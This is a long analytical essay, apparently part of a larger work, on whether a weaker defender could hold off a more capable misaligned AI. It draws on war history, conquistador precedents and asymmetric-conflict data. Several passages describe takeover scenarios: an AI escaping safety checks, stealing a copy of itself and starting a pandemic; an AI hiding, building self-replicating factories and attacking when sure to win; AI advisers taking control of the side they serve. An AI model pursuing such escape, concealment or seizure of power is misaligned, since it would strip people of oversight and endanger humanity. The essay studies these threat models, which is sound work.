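In a piece for Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy centre, Weisiger, a political scientist at the university, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to give a country real military advantages. But he thinks people overstate them because they forget that the enemy adapts.

One of his reasons comes from game theory. An army that always does the same thing is easier to defeat, so sensible armies vary their choices unpredictably. Suppose an attacker must cross one of two mountain passes, the defender can guard only one, and the attack succeeds only if the attacker picks the unguarded pass. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker gets through half the time, and no amount of intelligence can improve those odds because there is no pattern to find.

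The result is sound but narrow. Mixing strategies keeps the attacker from predicting the defender's choice, but it doesn't offset the attacker's other advantages. If better weapons let the attacker break through a guarded pass 60 percent of the time, its overall success rate rises from 50 to 80 percent, even though the defender still chooses which pass to guard by a fair coin flip. A more capable AI could gain a great deal by inventing new weapons or finding a third pass.

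Weisiger also gives evidence that even a brilliant plan has limits. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on deception, but it was also a gamble. If the French and British commanders had understood the plan sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they might have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AGI might pick the best available gamble, but it could still fail. On the ground, modern firepower destroys forces that bunch together, so defenders who disperse, hide and trade land for time are hard to break, and even the most efficient attack on them brings heavy losses.

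The advantage of speed is limited too. In Ukraine, each new type of drone has quickly met new jamming equipment, or simply netting. An AGI that could direct swarms of machines faster than people can react would still have to replace the ones it lost, and could do so only as fast as factories built them. Weisiger sees more scope for AGI in cyberattacks, but believes there is no reliable way to reach computers that aren't connected to outside networks. That may be too confident, since the Stuxnet worm got into the isolated control systems of an Iranian nuclear plant more than fifteen years ago, probably on a USB stick.

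He also points out that a military victory may not bring the political result the winner wanted. The United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq, but not for lack of military capacity. He argues that even a perfectly worded message would not persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and that people who suspected a message was AGI propaganda might resist harder.

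Weisiger imagines a moderate gap, in which one modern state faces another with an AGI that outperforms people on average but still has blind spots. He says the advantage would be larger against a military that has not adopted AI at all, and cites Iraq's army in 2003 as a warning to forces unprepared for modern battle. His point about Afghanistan applies to an AI that wants to govern people. A misaligned AI that did not need their cooperation could ignore their resistance unless the resistance did physical damage.

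### Most wars are limited

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the name "AGI realism" to the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead in building it. Critics of this view accept that better technology helps in war, but deny that it has often been enough to decide one. In most wars a state commits a fraction of its strength to a limited aim, and how much it is willing to commit matters more than how good its weapons are.

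Afghanistan is again the main example. The American economy was more than a thousand times the size of the Afghan one, and American technology was superior in every area. The war cost about 2.3 trillion dollars, and the Taliban still returned to power. The United States would probably have won decisively if it had used all its strength and accepted the human and political consequences, but it never wanted to win badly enough to do so. On this view, a defender can survive an enormous gap in technology as long as the stronger side holds back most of its strength.

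The same critics concede that technology becomes critical in a total war. This matters a great deal for a less capable defender, because a misaligned AI that wants control of the world would have a large stake in the outcome and no voters to tire of the war. Superintelligence might also make force so easy to use that even a limited commitment would overwhelm the defender. The critics doubt this, though mostly because they think nobody should be very confident of it. Their argument fits an AI with modest aims, which could go around people who were in its way instead of fighting them.

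### Luck and a head start

The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel assumes the widest gap in intelligence. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, he imagines an AI a hundred times smarter than a human at every kind of problem people work on, and he still wouldn't worry. He thinks people picture such an AI as the hero of a television series, who always finds a clever way out because the writers have provided one, though real situations often have none.

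Hoel argues that a superintelligence would at least draw with the best human chess player from the normal starting position, but that a weak player could beat it by trading off pieces if it started with only its king and pawns. In StarCraft, a real-time strategy game where players gather resources and build armies, he thinks the best humans would probably win consistently if the AI started 30 seconds late. The AI may think a hundred times faster, but its factories don't build any faster. He also argues that as games become more complex, luck and noise count for more, predictions get worse, and numbers and position matter more than skill.

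Hoel then describes a game called Conquer the World, in which one agent with few resources has to defeat every nation on Earth without dying. He thinks no strategy could win reliably, because humanity is so large and chaotic and the agent would know so little about it. He doubts that an AI that cannot predict next week's weather could conquer the world.

Chess gives some idea of how large the stronger side's handicap has to be for the weaker side to win. Strong programs now beat grandmasters in fast games even when they start without a knight, so a small material advantage is not always enough. But playing with only a king and pawns against a full set of pieces is hopeless for anyone. Hoel's claim about StarCraft is a sensible guess, but he reports no games that test it.

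The comparison with the weather is weaker because, as a reader replied under the essay, a plan can work in any weather, and people steer systems they can't predict.

Hoel therefore allows the defender to be vastly less intelligent, but only if it has an overwhelming advantage in everything else. A misaligned AI might be at that disadvantage when it first acted alone, but the disadvantage might not last. Another reader thought it more likely that people would give AI control themselves, by letting it make more and more decisions because it made better ones. An AI that had been running companies and power grids before it turned on people would already control many of the resources that matter in a conflict.

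## The case that a more capable adversary wins anyway

People who expect a more capable AI to win cite the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century as precedent, rather than the guerrilla wars of the twentieth. Within thirty years, a few small groups of Spaniards and Portuguese brought down two empires and seized several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean. They started from a position a little like that of one poor and ignorant agent facing every nation on Earth, for whom Hoel thinks no strategy could reliably bring victory.

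Kokotajlo (2020) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, written five years before *AI 2027*. He thought the conquistadors were counterexamples to a view he kept meeting, that an AI starting in a laboratory with little money could take over only if godlike intelligence or technology made it stronger than the rest of the world combined. He described that view in a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*.

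### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo is not a historian, and he first worked from Wikipedia. His figures for the forces are rough but mostly conventional.

| Commander | His own force | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, Mexico | About 500 men in 1519 | Aztec empire, several million people | Took the capital in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru | 168 men in 1532 | Inca empire, larger than the Aztec | Captured the emperor in 1532; Spanish control complete by 1572 |
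| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean | Usually about 1,000 men | Richer and more populous states, some with more cannon | Held Goa, Malacca and Hormuz by 1515 |

Cortés landed with 13 horses and a few cannon, in defiance of his superiors. On the way inland he fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, received him warily in Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people, and Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him. The governor of Cuba then sent a force about twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated it in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his own army. In the summer of 1520 the city revolted, and the Spaniards fought their way out by night with heavy losses. They came back in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, and took the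 city after a siege of nearly three months.

Pizarro's plan was similar. He promised the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, that he came in peace, then captured him in an ambush at their meeting and gave orders through him for months before killing him. He allied with some of the Inca generals, took the capital, Cuzco, and installed a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco escaped and raised a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco.

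Afonso had more support from home, and he wanted strategic ports rather than whole empires. Neither an epidemic nor a civil war among his enemies explains his success, and in several battles they had more gunpowder than he did.

### What a small advantage in skill can do

Spanish technology was better than that of the Aztecs and Incas, but not overwhelmingly so. The guns took about two minutes to reload, so the soldiers fought mostly with swords, and many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec quilted cloth, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better.

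Kokotajlo thinks the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic cunning, which came from experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent most of a century sailing down the African coast, taking ports and building forts. They had met many foreign peoples, while the rulers they attacked had never dealt with anyone like them. Before he read any histories of the conquest, Kokotajlo recorded his expectations in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He was 80 percent confident that the Aztecs understood Spanish technology and tactics worse than the Spaniards understood theirs, and 65 percent confident that the Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning.

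A small advantage could go so far because conquest compounds, with each victory bringing allies for the next battle. In the talk, Kokotajlo described a military takeover as a process of persuading people to obey you, which a conqueror does by beating rivals one at a time and by looking like the claimant everyone else is about to back. He estimated that 98 percent of Cortés's army was native while it was still fighting the Aztecs. One listener compared this with great fortunes. The richest people are not a million times cleverer or luckier than average, but they are good enough to stay on top of something that keeps growing. Kokotajlo agreed that how much a conqueror ends up with may therefore depend more on how much there is to conquer than on the size of his initial advantage.

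Similarly, an AI takeover might need no new physical technology, only better software for drones, hacking, intelligence analysis and propaganda. The early fighting might even be between human factions. Kokotajlo imagines a faction with AI advisers defeating a faction without them, and the advisers ending up in charge of the winners.

The conquests also count against Davidson's hope that misaligned AIs would betray one another to humans. The conquistadors often fought each other, but no local ruler benefited. Manco Inca sheltered several fugitives from the losing side of a civil war among the Spaniards, and they murdered him in the mid-1540s.

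### Disease, failed expeditions and ports

The main objection is that much of the conquest was due to smallpox. Matthew Barnett, one of the readers who pressed Kokotajlo on this point, argued that a society that loses most of its people has no working chain of command, so the credit for its fall should not go to a few hundred clever men. African history seems to support him. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, though many African states had technology no better than the Aztecs'. The difference was that Africans had long been exposed to Old World diseases, and malaria killed the invaders.

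Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had removed 90 percent of the Aztecs' strength, the conquest would still show that a side can beat an opponent 1,000 times its size, rather than 10,000 times. He also thought the death rate at the time of the conquest was closer to 50 percent than 90, similar to that of the Black Death, after which no small group of outsiders took over a European kingdom. He added the caveat "in times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his essay but withdrew it after reading three long histories.

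The dates partly support him. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had made his most important alliance and taken Moctezuma hostage. But it came when Cortés was at his weakest. It killed Moctezuma's successor within months, and as the lords of other towns died, Cortés gained a say in who replaced them. The epidemic helped his diplomacy as well as killing many of his enemies. In Peru, smallpox struck before Pizarro arrived, and it probably killed the emperor whose sons then fought the civil war.

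Tlaxcala, the city that sheltered Cortés in 1520, was an independent enemy of the Aztecs that had fought Cortés and then allied with him in 1519, for its own reasons. Kokotajlo's summary wrongly describes it as thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs, who had never ruled it. Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) attributes the conquest mainly to disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons, and treats Cortés's tactics as standard Spanish practice. This fits Kokotajlo's point about experience, but it means cunning explains less of the outcome. Pizarro had only a handful of guns when he seized Atahualpa at Cajamarca, so horses and swords did most of the killing.

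The surviving stories of gullible native rulers also come largely from the winners. Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire*, an undergraduate history paper, that the Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and made the native population look childlike.

Another objection is that Kokotajlo picked the successes. He answers that three men from one corner of Europe are unlikely to have conquered separate regions within one generation by coincidence, and that the Americas had no other empires as large as those conquered there for expeditions to fail against. He predicted that a third case would exist, then looked for one and found Afonso. When asked about failures, he guessed that six to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

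The Spanish also lost to people who fought back. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force that Cortés beat, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men, four of whom eventually reached Mexico. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no emperor to capture, killed two Spanish governors, drove the settlers out of most of their land around 1600 and stayed independent until the 1880s.

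The objection about disease applies least to Afonso, but he is also the weakest example of conquest, because he took ports and left the large states behind them standing. Kokotajlo says Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but that year he failed to take Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, and spices kept reaching the Mediterranean by that route. He secured Hormuz only in 1515. His biggest advantage was probably his ships, and enough naval power to hold a port isn't necessarily enough to hold a country.

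These objections narrow Kokotajlo's conclusion, but what remains is still bad news for a lagging defender. A small group with somewhat better tools and much more relevant experience can take over a far larger society if that society is divided and its power is concentrated in a few people the group can reach.

### Who would count as the weak side

Arreguín-Toft's data start in 1800, but applying his formula to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs shows how the two bodies of evidence fit together. Suppose the Aztecs had five million people and 100,000 warriors. Multiplying these and halving the result gives 250 billion. Cortés's expedition, treated as a population of 500 with an army of 500, scores 250,000. By this measure the Aztecs were a million times stronger, so the conquest was an upset by the weaker side.

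Treating Spain as the belligerent would remove most of that gap, since Spain had several million people. And by the final siege, Cortés's side had roughly as many fighters as the Aztecs. Arreguín-Toft left out wars in which the ratio moved dramatically towards equality, so he might well have dropped this one. A list built by his rules would tend to miss conquests in which a small side uses early gains to grow until it can win.

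The conquests show that a materially weaker side can win, as the Vietnamese did, but the conquerors had the advantage in relevant skill, as Japan did against China and Russia. A misaligned AI that had just begun to act would be in Cortés's position, materially weak but more skilled, so a high win rate for materially weak sides would be a reason for worry.

The analogy has limits that favour the defender. Moctezuma had no warning of what Spaniards did to rulers who let them in, while people have been writing about AI takeover for decades. In the discussion of his essay, Kokotajlo raised the contrasting case of Japan in the 1850s. The Dutch warned the Japanese government about Commodore Perry's American fleet before it arrived, the shogun stayed well away from the visitors, and Japan modernised without falling under foreign rule. Kokotajlo doubted that good information was the main reason,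 and suspected that Japanese unity or American restraint mattered more.

The Spaniards needed native labour and tribute, and their Tlaxcalan allies kept a privileged status under Spanish rule. But an AI that could build its own workforce would have less reason to keep its allies.

### Does a defender need everything the attacker has?

*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a short forum post, proposes that to hold off misaligned AI indefinitely, without itself harming humanity's prospects, a defending AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the AIs it defends against. Given the same resources as the attacker, it would have to be able to do all the damage the attacker could do. The defender might need more or less of each capability than the attacker has, and it might need extra ones, as police need to track suspects while terrorists don't.

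The post argues this mainly by analogy. Criminal hackers and security engineers need the same understanding of how computers fail, and each group can do the other's job. Both have to search for weaknesses, because a defender may not survive the first one an attacker finds. Even in a guerrilla war, when a patrol meets a band of insurgents, both groups have rifles and need to shoot straight.

If this is right, a defender that lacks some ability altogether will lose. But the post's conclusion that weak AI cannot defend against strong AI goes further than the thesis supports, because a defender could have every ability the attacker has, only at a lower level. An AI that is a few months behind could be in either position.

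The post also describes an important exception. An attacker has to find only one weakness, while a defender has to make sure there are none, but sometimes a single measure rules out a whole class of weaknesses. For example, seL4, a small operating system core, has a mathematical proof that its code does what its specification says. This excludes many common kinds of attack without anyone having to think of them, and writing such a proof takes different skills from hacking. Buterin's lamps and filters work in the same way, because a lamp that kills airborne viruses works regardless of who designed the virus or how.

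Measures like these have limits. The seL4 proof covers fewer than 10,000 lines of code, took many person-years, and assumes that the hardware works as specified. It also doesn't stop an attacker from bribing an administrator. General measures let a defender manage with less capability when someone can state in advance what has to hold, such as "this program never writes outside its memory" or "this air carries no live virus". Such conditions are harder to state for persuasion, military strategy and the invention of new weapons, and there the symmetry thesis looks about right.

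Readers commenting on *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* compare it with the strategy-stealing assumption, under which humans who start with most of the world's resources can keep their share by copying whatever a misaligned AI does to gain influence. This requires the defenders' AI to carry out the copied strategy about as well as the misaligned AI can. A defender whose AI lags behind might copy the plan only months later, or never understand it.

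An attacker can also choose where to attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* presents a "single domain theorem", which holds that if the attacker can win in one domain, and that win is enough for a takeover, the defender's strength in other domains is useless. Suppose a win in any one of five domains is enough, and the defender has an independent 90 percent chance of holding each. Its chance of holding all five is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. Adding layers of protection in one domain does not raise the chance of holding the others. The same analysis rates biology as strongly favouring attack at present and computer security as moderately favouring it, though it calls these ratings speculative.

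A defending AI also has a handicap unrelated to intelligence. It works for people who have to obey the law, so it cannot break into computers or spend stolen money, and it may have no right to stop a rival project that has not yet committed a crime. An attacker can do all of this. But the defender can openly draw on money, staff, public trust and the help of the authorities, and a government could give it wider legal powers.

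### Losing without seeing how

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that defenders could not list the attacks they need to stop. The AI Frontiers *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains their comparison with chess. Anyone can be sure that Stockfish, a strong chess program, will beat a human player, but not which moves it will make, because a person who could predict every move would play as well as Stockfish. Similarly, they think it is easy to predict that humanity would lose to a superintelligence, but hard to predict how.

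Yudkowsky and Soares compare the fight to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The cavalry would lose to weapons that nobody in 1825 had the science to imagine. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use science humans have not discovered and to think perhaps thousands of times faster than people. They do not think it would need to be that far ahead to win, though. According to AI Frontiers, their fictional takeover begins with an AI about as capable as a moderately gifted human genius, which wins because it can copy itself instantly, work without rest and coordinate the copies towards one goal.

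*The Problem*, a statement from the same institute, gives a reason to expect a large gap. In board games and protein structure prediction, AI systems spent little or no time at the level of the best human professionals before far surpassing them. Progress on general work has been slower. Language models have spent years within the range of human ability, better than most people at some tasks and worse at others, which gives defenders more time than progress in Go would suggest.

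The chess comparison also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. Hoel's king-and-pawns example illustrates that enough material can beat any amount of skill, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that humanity's advantage in material is not that large. Confidence in Stockfish rests on thousands of games against strong humans, and nobody has a record like that for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does give defenders a good reason not to feel safe merely because they can't think of a way to lose.

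Kraus thinks intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's story, an AI called Sable slips past its safety checks, steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus notes that better precautions might have stopped it at any step. He also finds it implausible that everyone else is so passive. When the story begins, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, but there is no meaningful regulation of AI. Kraus considers assumptions like these already unrealistic, and even less plausible in a future with AI that capable.

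Kraus's other objection is that a superintelligence would arrive in a world with billions of other capable AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans would not know how to steer those agents either, so the agents might cooperate and leave humans out. Kraus answers that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. The two sides disagree about how hard alignment is, and there can be a weaker aligned defender only if someone has at least partly solved it.

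### One hidden AI

Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that solving alignment might not be enough, even if aligned AIs are common. He expects the first very capable AIs to follow their owners' orders, and many people to own one before long. Sooner or later, he argues, someone will tell theirs to hide, build factories that can copy themselves, use them to make itself more intelligent, and attack when it is sure to win. If hiding in ordinary factories is too risky, the AI could build underground or away from Earth. This AI would be aligned with its owner, but a misaligned one could do the same without being told to.

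Defenders who follow Barak's condition and hold far more computing power than their enemies would still face the problem, because their count would miss the hidden AI until late. Herd describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma played once by many players, in which the first to attack probably wins. He thinks the least scrupulous owner is likely to attack first, since decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction, and that it is easier to set off explosions by surprise than to stop them.

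How soon a hidden AI could catch up with stronger defenders depends heavily on how much secrecy slows its growth. As an invented example, suppose the AI starts with a thousandth of the defenders' strength, or about ten doublings behind. If it doubles every three months while the defenders double once a year, it gains three doublings a year and catches up in a little over three years. If secrecy slows it to one doubling every nine months, it gains only a third of a doubling a year and needs about thirty years.

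One reader saw a contradiction between Herd's claim that the first attack wins and his doubt that the first developers would manage a "pivotal act", a single action that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. The reader argued that the first attacker could not stop others from displacing it unless such an act were feasible. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be bloody and dangerous, so responsible people may put it off until someone worse has acted. After the discussion he changed his forecast and expected the first groups with such AIs to attempt a pivotal act before the technology spread.

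Herd does not think disaster is certain. Nine countries have nuclear weapons and have so far avoided a nuclear war, and he thinks a handful of governments with superintelligent AIs could probably coexist for a time, though not indefinitely. A coalition could also watch everyone closely enough to catch a hidden project. People might lose their privacy as a result, although he mentions a proposal to protect it with encryption. He mainly hopes that the first people to command such an AI will see the danger, agree to a worldwide halt and share the benefits widely enough for other governments to accept the halt.

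He also quotes Eli Tyre, who reached a similar conclusion by listing the conditions it depends on. The decisive technology must favour either attackers or the more intelligent side, and someone must be able to develop and use it cheaply or quietly. Tyre thinks these conditions are likely to hold because an attacker can pick whichever technology meets them. A defender with the less capable AI would need to make hostile projects both expensive and conspicuous in every field where a more intelligent opponent could win outright.

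## Strategy mismatch: whether the weaker side can choose how to fight

An attacker that can choose where to attack has an advantage over a defender that must be ready everywhere. Arreguín-Toft thinks weaker sides have won wars with a similar advantage, by choosing a way of fighting that the stronger side's forces cannot counter. He opens his article with the October 1974 heavyweight title fight, in which Muhammad Ali leaned back on the ropes and let George Foreman, the harder puncher, wear himself out. Ali knocked Foreman down in the eighth round and won.

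### Four strategies and four pairings

The theory assumes that the strong side attacks and the weak side defends, and it gives each of them two strategies. The strong side has these:

- **Direct attack.** It tries to capture or destroy the enemy's armed forces. A fast tank advance that cuts an army off from its supplies counts as direct, because the army is still the target.
- **Barbarism.** Arreguín-Toft uses this word for systematic violations of the laws of war, above all violence against civilians. He classes it as indirect. It includes bombing campaigns that go on killing civilians after the evidence shows little military effect.

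The weak side has these:

- **Direct defence.** Its army tries to stop the attacker's army. A limited first strike, such as Japan's on Pearl Harbor in 1941, also counts if it aims to cripple the enemy's ability to attack.
- **Guerrilla warfare.** Its fighters avoid battle and cost the attacker soldiers, supplies and above all time, until the attacker no longer wants to go on.

These make four pairings. If both sides fight directly, they agree on what it means to lose a battle or a capital city, and the strong side can use its full power, so it should win quickly. If the strong side attacks directly and the weak side fights as guerrillas, the attacker finds few targets for its guns and aircraft and kills civilians instead, which brings the guerrillas recruits. If the strong side bombs the cities of a country whose army is defending it, the army survives and the population tends to become more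 determined, as Londoners did under German bombing. But if the strong side uses violence against civilians to fight guerrillas, Arreguín-Toft expects it to win, because guerrillas depend on civilians for food, information and recruits.

The weak side therefore wants a mismatch, and the strong side wants the two approaches to match. But a weak side that chooses guerrilla war can't hold ground, so it leaves its farms, towns and families in the enemy's hands and relies on the enemy's restraint. France considered a guerrilla war after its defeat at Sedan in 1870. It had the terrain and the popular support, but surrendered when it faced the loss of Paris.

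### Results for 173 wars

Arreguín-Toft could classify the strategies in 173 of his wars. The pairing of strategies stayed the same in 134 of them and changed in 29, for which he used the last pairing. In the other ten, the sides fought in several ways at once, and he judged which pairing had, on balance, decided the war. Adrien Schu, a doctoral student, gives the totals from the 2005 book in a French Ministry of Defence review titled *How the Weak Win Wars. A theory of asymmetric conflict*. The numbers of wins below are calculated from the percentages.

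| Approaches | Wars | Won by the weaker side | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 151 | 35 | 23.2% |
| Opposite | 22 | 14 | 63.6% |

Weak sides won nearly three times as often when the two sides' approaches differed, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. But only 22 of the wars were mismatched, so the weak side's true win rate in such wars could be anywhere from about 43 to 80 percent. Weak sides that received no outside help were still three times as likely to win with a mismatch as without one, so outside help does not explain the gap.

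The Taliban fought the United States both conventionally and as guerrillas. In 2001 they tried to hold cities and front lines against American air power and their Afghan enemies, and they lost within weeks. According to the publisher's summary of Arreguín-Toft's book, his theory explains this quick American victory. The Taliban's later success as guerrillas also fits the theory.

But the table also shows that the two sides fought in the same way in 87 percent of the wars, so most weak sides either could not create a mismatch or did not try.

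Lyall and Wilson object that a simple table like this cannot separate strategy from the circumstances that lead to it. Guerrilla war is more attractive to a people with mountains to hide in and a friendly neighbour, and such a people might be hard to defeat however it fought. Arreguín-Toft also codes each war by its last pairing of approaches, so a war moves into the other row of the table whenever the strong side finds an answer to a mismatch. The Boer War, for example, counts as a strong-side victory with matching approaches because the British answered guerrilla war with concentration camps. The figure of 63.6 percent therefore describes mismatches that lasted, and a weak side that creates a mismatch can't count on it lasting.

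A comment signed by Arreguín-Toft, under Richardson's *Book Review* (2011) in the Small Wars Journal, describes a test he left out of his book. He ran sets of 100 plays in the American football video game *Madden 2000*, changing only the pairing of the two teams' plays, and found a statistically significant effect. His advisers and editors thought a football game would damage his credibility. The result is plausible, but football teams field equal numbers of players, so the test doesn't show how large a gap a good choice of play can close.

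### Four wars at once in Vietnam

Arreguín-Toft divides the American war in Vietnam into four interactions, one for each pairing of strategies. They overlapped in time, and by his account all four turned out as the theory predicts.

| Interaction | American approach | Communist approach | Loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of the North, 1965–68 | Indirect | Direct: fighters, radar and missiles | United States |
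| Battles between regular units, 1965–69 | Direct | Direct | North Vietnam |
| Guerrilla war in the South, 1965–73 | Direct: search-and-destroy missions | Indirect | United States |
| Guerrilla war in the South, 1965–73 | Indirect: killing of guerrilla leaders, forced resettlement | Indirect | Guerrillas |

The Rolling Thunder bombing campaign was meant to hurt North Vietnam until it stopped supporting the guerrillas in the South. McNamara eventually reported that the destroyed targets had no military value. The Air Force still believed in strategic bombing and concluded that politicians had chosen the wrong targets or held back too much.

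In open battle the Americans destroyed one North Vietnamese unit after another. Hanoi's leaders studied these battles and decided that their regular units would always lose unless they caught the Americans at a great disadvantage. Their soldiers learned to get so close, so quickly, that the Americans could not call in artillery or aircraft without hitting their own men, and Hanoi moved more of its resources into the guerrilla war. Both changes made American firepower less effective.

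American soldiers then had to look for an enemy who avoided them. They relied on artillery and air strikes that killed many civilians and lost the support of people they needed. The United States did better with Phoenix, a programme that identified and killed or captured leaders of the Viet Cong, the southern guerrillas. A Vietnamese foreign minister later admitted that Phoenix had wiped out many communist bases in the South.

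Some of this account is doubtful. Arreguín-Toft places the Strategic Hamlets programme, which moved villagers into fortified settlements, after 1965, but it ran mainly in 1962 and 1963, before American combat troops arrived. He also suggests that Phoenix may have provoked the Tet Offensive of January 1968, but Phoenix had barely started by then.

Hanoi could change its approach because it had two kinds of forces, one trained for battle and the other for guerrilla war. The United States had almost only the first kind. The main exception was a Marine Corps scheme that stationed small platoons in villages alongside local fighters. Each platoon secured its village, then patrolled outwards until it met the area secured by the next platoon. This worked against the guerrillas, but slowly, and it showed villagers that their own government could not protect them.

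Schu objects that if the Americans had defeated the communists militarily by 1969 and had won the last of the four interactions, then each side's willingness to continue decided the war, rather than the pairing of strategies. Arreguín-Toft answers that the two mismatched interactions prolonged the war, which gave American opinion time to turn against it. On this account, a weak side that achieves a mismatch still needs an opponent who can lose patience.

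### How much of the trend the theory explains

Arreguín-Toft also uses mismatches to explain why weak sides won more often over time. He argues that after the Second World War, armies in different regions copied different models. The United States, its European allies and the Soviet Union prepared for fast mechanised war, while rebels in Algeria, Vietnam, Cuba and Malaya copied Mao Zedong's long guerrilla campaign in China. Their approaches were therefore mismatched when they fought.

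Mismatches did become more common. They made up 5.9 percent of asymmetric wars in 1800–49, 10.1 percent in 1850–99, 16.1 percent in 1900–49 and 22.2 percent from 1950 to 1998. Whether this is enough to explain the trend is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose weak sides had always won 23.2 percent of matched wars and 63.6 percent of mismatched ones, so that only the mix changed. Their expected share of wins would be:

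- **1800–49:** 0.941 × 23.2 + 0.059 × 63.6 = 25.6 percent
- **1950–98:** 0.778 × 23.2 + 0.222 × 63.6 = 32.2 percent

The change in the mix adds fewer than 7 points, while the actual share rose by 39 points, from 11.8 to 51.2 percent, so the growing number of mismatches accounts for about a sixth of the rise. The percentages for the mix come from the 2001 article and the win rates from the 2005 book. The two lists of wars differ slightly, but far too little to affect this conclusion.

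The weak sides' record improved most in wars where both sides fought the same way. Schu reports that they won 7 percent of these in 1800–49 and 32 percent in 1950–2003. If the share of such wars had never changed, that improvement alone would have raised weak sides' overall win rate by about 24 points. He concludes that some other factor must have helped weak sides however they fought.

The list in Arreguín-Toft's article has twelve such wins since 1950. Six came in wars between regular armies: four near-draws, such as Korea, and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The other six were Algeria, Cyprus, Vietnam, Eritrea, the Soviet war in Afghanistan and Chechnya.

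Vietnam is an odd entry on the list, since a footnote in the same article calls it a mismatch. Algeria and Afghanistan are included because France and the Soviet Union used violence against civilians, which makes both sides' approaches indirect. The theory predicts that the strong side wins when both sides use the same approach, but France and the Soviet Union lost. Arreguín-Toft replies that France had "won" in Algeria before it gave up, and according to Schu, he concedes that Afghanistan is a counterexample.

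Many readers would code Vietnam, Algeria, Afghanistan and the French war in Indochina as mismatches. If all four move to that row, weak sides won 18 of 26 mismatched wars and 31 of 147 matched ones, and mismatches since 1950 rise from 8 wars in 36 to 11. The expected share of weak-side wins then rises from 24 to 36 percent, which accounts for 12 of the 39 points in the trend. Even with this generous coding, the theory leaves more than two thirds of the trend unexplained, though it does better at predicting which weak sides win.

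### Why the stronger side did not switch

A mismatch lasts only until the stronger side adapts its strategy. Schu asks why weak sides would have learned from one another's successes while strong sides failed to learn from their own defeats.

The Americans in Vietnam partly did learn, but could not act on what they learned. Robert Komer, a senior official in the war effort from 1966 to 1968, explains why in *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* (1972), written for the RAND Corporation. Counterinsurgency, which means protecting the population and winning it over, had a prominent place in American policy as early as 1955. But the army had trained and equipped itself to fight the Russians in Central Europe, and it fought the same way in Vietnam. Nobody tried counterinsurgency on a large scale until 1967, because no single agency was responsible for it and each preferred to do more of what it already did.

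Komer thinks the same habits slowed the army's learning. Officers went home after short tours and took their experience with them. The army rewarded them for conformity, and hardly anyone analysed performance systematically. It did adapt in the ways that suited it, by using helicopters and electronic sensors. The effort involved almost 550,000 American troops at its peak and cost more than 150 billion dollars.

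Arreguín-Toft adds that the original choice was reasonable. The United States and the Soviet Union each saw the other as the main threat, and a force built for tank battles in Germany can't become a counterinsurgency force when it has to fight in a jungle instead.

Lyall and Wilson doubt that military bureaucracy is the whole explanation, because armies of very different countries made the same choice. They find almost no correlation between an army's mechanisation and its country's power or type of government. The first industrial countries to build such armies had invested so much in them that change became expensive. Poorer countries then copied the model, some because a superpower rebuilt their armies and others because tanks were a mark of a modern state. Afghanistan, Angola, Algeria and Yemen ended up at least as mechanised as Britain or Germany, although some of them were threatened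 mostly by rebels at home. Lyall and Wilson call the result a monoculture, in which everyone prepared for the same kind of war and left an opening for anyone willing to fight with more primitive methods.

An essay published by the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences argues that strong states now use more indirect methods themselves, such as sanctions, export controls and frozen bank accounts. It predicts more long conflicts in which both sides fight indirectly. If Arreguín-Toft's theory extends to such methods, weak sides will find it harder to get a strategy mismatch.

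All of these explanations are about failures to adapt. The strong sides had the resources to fight differently, and some of their own people told them to. Training, equipment, careers and imitation stopped them, and the strong sides took years to change even when they were losing.

### A shortage of planning instead of a shortage of arms

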